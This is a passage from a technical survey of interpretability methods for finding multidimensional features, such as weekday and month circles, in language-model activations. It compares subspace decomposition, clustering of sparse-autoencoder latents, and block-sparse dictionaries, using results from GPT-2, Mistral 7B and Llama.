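The problem with all these regions is that each activation gets one main label even though it contains many features. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, avoid this by searching for perpendicular subspaces that together make up the whole activation space. Each activation then has a component in every subspace, and its nearest neighbours can differ between subspaces. They might be tokens of the same word in one subspace and tokens from texts on the same topic in another.

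The method finds the subspaces by making these nearest neighbours as close as possible. Suppose one feature takes one of three values in the horizontal plane and another takes one of two values along the vertical axis, giving six possible sums. Projecting the sums onto the horizontal plane leaves only three distinct points, because it removes the vertical feature. Projecting them onto a vertical plane usually leaves six. In realistic data with many more values, the right division brings points closer together, while a wrong one mixes the features and spreads the points out.

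Huang and Hahn search for the rotation $R$ of the activation space that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{m \neq n} \operatorname{dist}\bigl(h_n^{(s)}, h_m^{(s)}\bigr) ,$$

where $h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in subspace $s$ after the rotation. They start with many small subspaces of equal size. During training, they regularly estimate the mutual information between pairs of subspaces, and merge two if knowing one part still reveals too much about the other. This resembles the test for separability, but as a step in the search rather than a check at the end.

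The method was first tested on an artificial network that stored 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features were in two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. Without being given the features, the method divided the space into two six-dimensional subspaces, each containing one group.

In GPT-2 small, the subspaces often had consistent meanings. For the word "a" in a text about licences, Huang and Hahn found that one subspace encoded the current word, another the previous word "under", a third the position in the text and a fourth the topic. They interpreted each subspace by searching about a million activations for those that pointed in nearly the same direction within it.

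They also used five pieces of information that earlier research had located in GPT-2, such as the previous token or the starting year in a comparison of dates. They replaced the activation one subspace at a time and measured the effect on the output. If one subspace holds the information, it should account for most of the effect. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures this concentration. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single one has nearly all of it. The averages over the five tests are:

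| Effect measured | Huang and Hahn | Clustered SAE latents | Better PCA version | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Per dimension | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Per unit of variance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Average of all three | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

In Huang and Hahn's main comparison, their subspaces score 0.71 and subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents score 0.56. This advantage appears only after dividing the effect by the size or variance of each subspace. The total effect is about equally concentrated in both, which suggests that the clusters of latents put more of the effect into large subspaces. Huang and Hahn also chose their settings by performance on these tests, so their scores are probably somewhat too high.

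The method worked on larger models too. In one set of prompts, a text falsely stated that Max Planck had won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later left the same sentence unfinished. The model could complete it with "Physics" from its own knowledge or copy "Literature" from the text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 256-dimensional subspace affected only the use of stored knowledge, while a 64-dimensional one was important for copying from the text. PCA and the other baselines typically gave subspaces that affected both.

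Of these methods, this one comes closest to finding multidimensional features. Its subspaces have several dimensions, carry consistent information and affect the model's output. Huang and Hahn compare each group of mutually exclusive features to an irreducible feature. Still, a subspace for the current word is more like a variable that can hold thousands of values than like the weekday circle. The method looks for subspaces that depend little on one another, but it doesn't test whether a subspace could be split into separate features.

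It is also too coarse to isolate a plane, because Huang and Hahn start with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions. The subspaces have to be exactly perpendicular to one another, so the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small have room for at most 24 of them. Superposition is possible inside a subspace but not between subspaces. Even if the starting subspaces were planes, there would be room for only 384, far fewer than the number of features the model presumably has. Some of the smaller subspaces also had no clear interpretation.

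The weekday plane would probably lie inside the subspace for the current word, along with much else, so the method could be useful as a preprocessing step. Projecting weekday activations onto this subspace should remove much of the variation from topic, position and previous words, without requiring an SAE. The projected vectors might then be clean enough for k-subspaces or even PCA to find the ring. The main risk is that part of the weekday plane lies outside the subspace, in which case the projection would remove that part too.

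## The alternative of clustering SAE latents

In most searches for unknown multidimensional features, researchers have clustered an SAE's decoder directions instead of activations. This approach relies on the SAE splitting each feature among several latents, and on a similarity measure that can group those latents. Researchers understand the splitting fairly well but still disagree about which similarity measure to use.

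### Why SAEs tile a plane

Suppose a feature fills a circle of radius one. Four latents, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point exactly. At angle $\theta$ their strengths add up to $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages 1.27 over the circle. Twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart can also reconstruct every point exactly, using the two nearest latents, and their strengths add up to 1.02 on average. If an SAE is trained with a penalty on total strength, the penalty is therefore a fifth lower with twelve latents than with four, for the same reconstruction.

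Dalili and Mahdavi prove a more general version of this. A penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of strength makes every active latent too weak by $\lambda$, so two perpendicular latents leave an error of length $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$ along the diagonal between them. A new latent on that diagonal would at first reduce the reconstruction loss by $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$ per unit of strength, while adding only $\lambda$ to the penalty. The same argument works for any other direction in the feature's subspace, on the part of the data that lies on the same side of each axis. Adding latents thus lowers the loss even when the existing ones span the subspace. The proof covers SAEs that penalise the sum of the strengths, but not TopK SAEs, which instead keep a fixed number of the strongest latents.

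Engels and colleagues saw the same thing in toy SAEs trained on a circle. With two latents, the SAE used both on every point. With ten, the latents spread out around the circle, and only some were active at any point. They then put two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, drew each data point from one circle or the other, and trained an SAE with 64 latents. Almost every latent in use lay in one of the two planes, and clustering the decoder directions separated the two sets perfectly. But each data point contained only one feature, which made the task much easier than it would be with real activations.

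Dalili and Mahdavi also give a lower bound on the number of latents that tiling requires. Suppose a feature has dimension $d_i$ and radius $t$, and the SAE can spend at most $k$ latents on it per token, with $k$ smaller than $d_i$. To rebuild every value of the feature with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the number of latents $N$ must satisfy

$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_i - k)/k} ,$$

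where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a plane and one latent per token, the exponent is 1, so halving the error takes about twice as many latents. This matches the circle, where the largest error is 0.26 of the radius with 12 latents and 0.13 with 24. For a six-dimensional feature and one latent per token, the exponent is 5, and halving the error takes 32 times as many. Three latents per token bring the exponent back down to 1. Once $k$ reaches $d_i$, a basis of $d_i$ latents is enough and the feature need not split at all.

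The bound assumes that the feature takes every value in some continuous patch of directions, but the days of the week take only seven separate values. The version for sums of features also assumes the same limit on the number of active features as the additive model's recovery condition, and real models probably exceed that limit. So the bound explains why tiling happens, but it can't be used to predict how many latents a real SAE will use for a feature.

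Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of the budget more directly on artificial data. They summed four features at a time, each with between 1 and 16 dimensions, and trained TopK SAEs on the sums. With 64 active latents per input, the SAE used about 32 latents in total for a 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension, probably one for each sign. With 32 active latents, it used 647 and explained only 47% of the variance within the feature's subspace, down from 93% with 64. It used eight latents for a four-dimensional feature in both cases. A TopK SAE with enough active latents may therefore represent a plane with about four latents that point in perpendicular or opposite directions, and a method that groups latents by similar direction would miss them.

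### Five circles in about 2,500 clusters

Engels and colleagues measured the similarity between latents by the cosine between their decoder directions. The basic version of their method links every pair of latents whose cosine exceeds a threshold and takes each connected piece of the resulting graph as a cluster. Latents on opposite sides of a ring have a cosine of −1, but they can end up in the same cluster because a chain of neighbours connects them. With 12 evenly spaced latents, neighbours have a cosine of 0.87. Latents from different clusters always have a cosine below the threshold, so the clusters span nearly perpendicular subspaces, as the additive model requires of features.

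The researchers then plotted the principal components of the activations rebuilt from each cluster. The two searches went as follows:

| | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | Mistral 7B, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clustering | spectral, using the angles between directions | graph of nearest neighbours |
| Clusters | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Inspected by eye | about 500 | about 2,000 |
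| Circles found | days, months, years of the 20th century | days, months |
| Time per plot | under 10 minutes | under 20 minutes |

Spectral clustering was difficult with Mistral 7B's 65,536 latents, so the researchers used a simpler graph method. They linked each latent to the two others with the most similar directions, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and used the remaining connected groups as clusters, which contained between 2 and 1,000 latents.

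Inspection found one circle per 170 clusters in GPT-2 and one per 1,000 in Mistral 7B. Based on the stated maximum times, making the plots took up to 83 hours of processing for GPT-2 and 667 hours for Mistral 7B, spread over many machines. Much of this processing was avoidable, because a single pass of the SAE over the text gives the strengths of all latents and therefore the data for every plot. Human inspection is harder to avoid, though the irreducibility score could put the clusters in a useful order.

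To test how much the settings matter, Engels and colleagues varied the threshold and the number of neighbours in Mistral 7B and looked for the cluster that overlapped most with the original weekday cluster. The number of neighbours made little difference. When the threshold was too low, all the latents merged into one cluster, and when it was too high, each latent formed its own. The weekday cluster appeared across a reasonably wide range of thresholds in between. This is reassuring for weekdays, but a feature with more widely spaced latents could need a lower threshold, and researchers can't check this for features they haven't found.

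Engels and colleagues give four possible reasons for finding so few features:

1. They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters.
2. Most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions.
3. The clustering may be too weak to find some of them.
4. There may not be many to find.

There is some evidence for the first three. Two of the top-scoring GPT-2 clusters, one for "such" and one for "B", show some grouping by the next token, which suggests a structure that the researchers could see but not name. Their plots showed two components at a time, so a sphere would have looked like a filled disc. And most clusters do not look like tilings of anything flat. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder directions of the same SAEs by similar methods and counted how many principal components were needed to explain 80% of the variance among the directions in each cluster.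 The median cluster had 2.18 latents per component in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral 7B. These values are closer to the roughly 1.3 expected for perpendicular directions with no shared structure than to the six expected for twelve latents around a circle.

Levinson ran k-subspaces on decoder directions and also found few candidates, 13 from 1,280 groups, although he was looking for simplices rather than circles. Low yields are also compatible with the fourth reason, which these searches don't rule out.

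### Similar directions or similar activity

Bhalla and colleagues object to using cosines at all. A few latents that span a feature's subspace can have perpendicular directions, and when many latents tile a feature, those that cover distant parts of it can point in very different directions. For example, in most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B, some latents responded to the last digit of years in the 20th century, becoming active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 and a latent for the 1950s both help to locate 1957, but there is no obvious reason for them to point the same way.

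Their restricted-reconstruction test measures how far an SAE spreads a feature out. The test picks latents one at a time, always taking the decoder direction that explains the most of the feature's remaining variance, and then measures how much of the feature the chosen latents can rebuild by themselves. Bhalla and colleagues first ran it on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, four of which were present in each data point. The result depended on the number of latents that the SAE could use per data point, and they distinguish three outcomes:

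- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents spans the feature's subspace, and all of them are active together.
- Shattering: each latent covers its own part of the feature, and the latents are hardly ever active together.
- Dilution: many redundant latents overlap, with several active at each point and no small group that is sufficient.

The SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B are a case of dilution, since they have many overlapping latents per feature. A method for grouping latents therefore has to handle latents that are active together, latents that exclude each other, and mixtures of the two.

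Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on three known features (colours, days and temperature), using the top three latents for each:

| Measure | What makes two latents similar | Separated the features? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Their directions | No |
| Correlation | Their strengths rise and fall together | No |
| Pointwise mutual information | They coincide more often than chance predicts | Less clearly |
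| Conditional co-activation | One is often active when the other is | Yes |
| Ising coupling | They depend on each other directly | Yes |

This comparison is very small: nine latents form 36 pairs, only nine of them within the same feature, and the verdict comes from looking at the pattern in a nine-by-nine grid. The choice of latents may also have put the cosine at a disadvantage. If the top three came from the same greedy procedure as the reconstruction test, the procedure chose each new latent to explain what the previous ones had left over, so it was unlikely to pick latents with similar directions. Three latents spaced evenly around a ring have cosines of −0.5 with each other, but the latents between them, which the comparison left out, would have linked them in a chain. Engels and colleagues did find the weekdays with cosines. The comparison therefore shows that cosines can fail, but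 not how often they do when all the latents are present.

The Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, treats each latent as a switch. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if latent $i$ is active on a token and $-1$ if it is not. The model gives each combination of switches the probability

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Bigr) .$$

The number $h_i$ reflects how often latent $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is zero if latents $i$ and $j$ are independent once the states of all the others are known. So if two latents are active together only because each tends to accompany a third, their coupling is zero even though they are correlated. Within a feature, capture gives positive couplings, shattering gives negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture.

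To find features, Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings by predicting each latent's state from the other latents' states, with a penalty that sets weak couplings to zero. They ignore the couplings' signs, since both attraction and exclusion can mean that latents belong together. They then use a standard algorithm to divide the latents into strongly connected communities, and check whether a few principal components account for most of the variance in the strengths of each community's latents.

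Bhalla and colleagues applied this to an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 latents, which have about 537 million possible couplings. The communities included temperature, colours and political bias, which the researchers already knew about. Another, which was new to them, represents uncertainty in scientific writing, such as the size of a measurement error or the imprecision of a result. This is a more interesting discovery than another calendar circle, because nobody would have thought to write a template for it. But these are selected examples, not a count, so we can't compare the yield with that of Engels and colleagues. Bhalla and colleagues also report no intervention on the new feature.

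Exclusion is also difficult to detect when latents are rarely active. Suppose the "Monday" latent and the "Tuesday" latent are each active on 50 of every million tokens. If they were independent, they would coincide about once in 400 million tokens. Even in a corpus of 500 million tokens, finding no coincidence would be weak evidence that they exclude each other, and a "Monday" latent would appear to exclude a "poodle" latent just as much. On tokens that name a weekday, each latent would be active about a seventh of the time, and independent latents would coincide on one token in 49. A few hundred of these tokens would be enough to detect the exclusion. Conditioning is thus useful for clustering latents as well as activations, but both require suspecting the family in advance.

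Bhalla and colleagues describe regrouping latents as an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once make the statistics less clear. Engels and colleagues had suggested linking two latents if they have similar directions or are active on similar sets of tokens. This would keep the chains of neighbours around a ring and add links between latents with different directions, but latents that are never active on the same token could still be linked only by similar directions.

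Decoder directions can also be clustered by density. Algorithms such as DBSCAN find points that have enough close neighbours, join those that are near each other into clusters, and leave isolated points unassigned. They don't need the number of clusters in advance and can find clusters shaped like a ring or any other curve. In its simplest form, DBSCAN is equivalent to finding the connected components of a graph with a similarity threshold, so it is just as sensitive to that threshold. It also uses only the directions, and the objection of Bhalla and colleagues applies to it in full.

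### Dictionaries made of subspaces

If an SAE breaks up planes because each latent has only one direction, one solution is to give each unit several directions. The subspace-aware SAE (SASA) of Dalili and Mahdavi divides its decoder directions into groups of equal size. For each activation, the encoder computes a short vector of coefficients per group. The SASA keeps the groups whose vectors have the largest norms, sets the others to zero, and sums the contributions of the remaining groups. Within an active group, the coefficients can be positive or negative and are not penalized individually, so tiling a plane with many directions no longer reduces the sparsity penalty. A separate penalty shrinks directions that a group does not need.

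For a single feature that evenly fills a sphere, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution puts the whole feature in one group. They have no such proof for sums of features, so the case for SASA on real models rests on experiments. In the main one, they trained it on layer 7 of GPT-2 with 4,096 groups of six directions, 20 of them active per token, and compared it with three types of ordinary SAE that had the same number of directions and training tokens:

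| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality retained | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters of words | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption (lower is better) occurs when a feature's main latents are weak or inactive on some inputs where the feature is present, and other latents represent it instead. The concept families include weekdays, months, colours and countries. Prediction quality measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation, on a scale where the original activation scores 100% and a vector of zeros scores 0%. SASA loses 1.3% on this scale, more than four times the 0.3% lost by the best ordinary SAE. On Mistral 7B, SASA retained slightly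 more than the SAE of Engels and colleagues (95.1% against 94.1%), but that SAE is an older design, so whether SASA does worse may depend on which SAE it is compared with.

The test of predicting family members checks, for example, whether the units that detect weekdays also reveal which day it is. SASA could use one group of six directions and the ordinary SAEs could use up to six latents, but each unit had to be active on at least half of the family's examples. A latent that responds only to "Monday" fails this condition, even though seven such latents, one for each day, would identify the day perfectly. The result is therefore good evidence that a single SASA group distinguishes the members of a family, but much weaker evidence that ordinary SAEs lack the information. With a budget of 24 directions, the gap narrowed to 94.8% against 86.7%.

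In Mistral 7B, the averages for the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order within a single SASA group. On prompts where a month name was likely, removing the activation's component in the subspace of the group that best detects months lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%. Doing the same with the weekday group lowered it only to 85%. The model evidently uses the month subspace, but almost half of the probability remained, so much of what the model needs to produce a month must lie outside it.

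A group is not necessarily one feature, though. One six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, with each family in its own region. This is the same fault as a merger in k-subspaces, and a researcher would have to cluster the group's activations to separate the families. Conversely, eight groups in Mistral 7B respond to month names, and the two strongest account for only 67% of their combined activity. The size of a group also doesn't reveal the dimension of its feature. On artificial data, groups that represented one-dimensional features used an average of 7.1 dimensions without the shrinking penalty and 4.2 with it.

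Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, develop the same idea, which they call block-sparse featurizers, and apply it to vision models. They compare three versions. One resembles SASA without the shrinking penalty, another makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding, and a third shrinks every block and eliminates those that are too short. On artificial sums of known shapes, a single block recovered between 93% and 97% of a shape's variance, depending on the version, while a single latent of an ordinary SAE recovered 53%. The mixture of factor analyzers, which Shafran and colleagues used to divide activations into regions, recovered only 38%, because it assigns each data point to one region even though the data are sums. When Fel and colleagues kept its learned subspaces but let several contribute at once, the figure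 rose to 88%. The artificial data fit the additive model exactly, which favours methods that assume it. Still, the increase shows that regions can contain good subspaces even when points are assigned to regions wrongly.

Real activations have no known shapes to compare with, and larger blocks always reconstruct them better, so Fel and colleagues count the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The list of active units takes the largest share of the bits, and it is much shorter for blocks. If a dictionary has 8,192 blocks of four directions and 16 blocks are active, naming them takes about 164 bits. Naming 64 active latents out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits, although both descriptions use 64 numbers. Larger blocks shorten the list but require more numbers per active block. For the vision model DINOv3, the total was lowest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and lower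 than for single directions at every dictionary size tested. Blocks with 16 dimensions available used about three on average.

This is some support for the suggestion that Engels and colleagues found few features because most have more than two dimensions. But images show a three-dimensional world, and the concepts in text might have different dimensions. A block for the orientation of curves in the image classifier InceptionV1 shows how a simple variable can take up more dimensions than expected. The block covers the full circle of angles, while each neuron or SAE latent covers only a narrow range. As the curve makes a full rotation, the activations go round a circle once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. Karkada and colleagues predict the same kind of series for weekdays.

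Dictionaries of subspaces make it largely unnecessary to cluster latents, since the grouping happens during training. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that a block recovers a known shape better than the same number of SAE directions, even when the SAE's best directions for that shape are chosen. They also expect that block sparsity will not suit every kind of model. Candidates still need testing, because a block can hold two features or part of one. Block dictionaries also don't fully replace clustering activations, because they have a limited number of units and learn from general text, so they can miss rare features just as an SAE can.

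### What this route inherits from the SAE

Clustering latents cannot recover features that the SAE missed. If the SAE learned only part of a feature, the feature's cluster may still show a convincing shape, and the plot would not reveal that some dimensions are missing.

The latents also depend on how the SAE was trained. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs with different designs on the same layer and found that their decoder directions matched poorly. But on activations from a single known feature, the patterns of latent strengths across the feature's values matched well. Different SAEs seem to divide the same shape among their latents differently, which is a good reason to trust a cluster more than its individual latents. The comparison did not vary the random seed. It also used features that the researchers had already located, so it does not show that an unsupervised search would find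 the same clusters in two SAEs.

Training an SAE is the slowest part of this method unless a suitable one is already public. Engels and colleagues used published SAEs for GPT-2 but trained their own for Mistral 7B, using one V100 graphics processor. Running the model on a billion tokens and saving the activations took about 60 hours, and training SAEs for three layers took another 36. At two bytes per number, the activations of a single layer would fill about 8 terabytes. Dalili and Mahdavi, using a newer processor, found that producing activations from Mistral 7B took about 25 times as long as training on them. Running the language model takes most of the time in both cases, and learning a dictionary of subspaces also requires it.

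At the speed implied by the 60 hours, the 20,000 date tokens in the invented run, each with 16 tokens of context, would take little more than a minute to process. The difference is so large because an SAE has to learn all of the model's common features, whereas a conditioned search needs data on only one family. Subtracting an SAE's reconstruction from the activations would require training an SAE too, but regression and centring don't. Clustering latents becomes more attractive when a public SAE is available. Comparing all 65,536 decoder directions with each other takes seconds on a graphics processor, and the result covers every family the SAE has learned, including those nobody thought to list.
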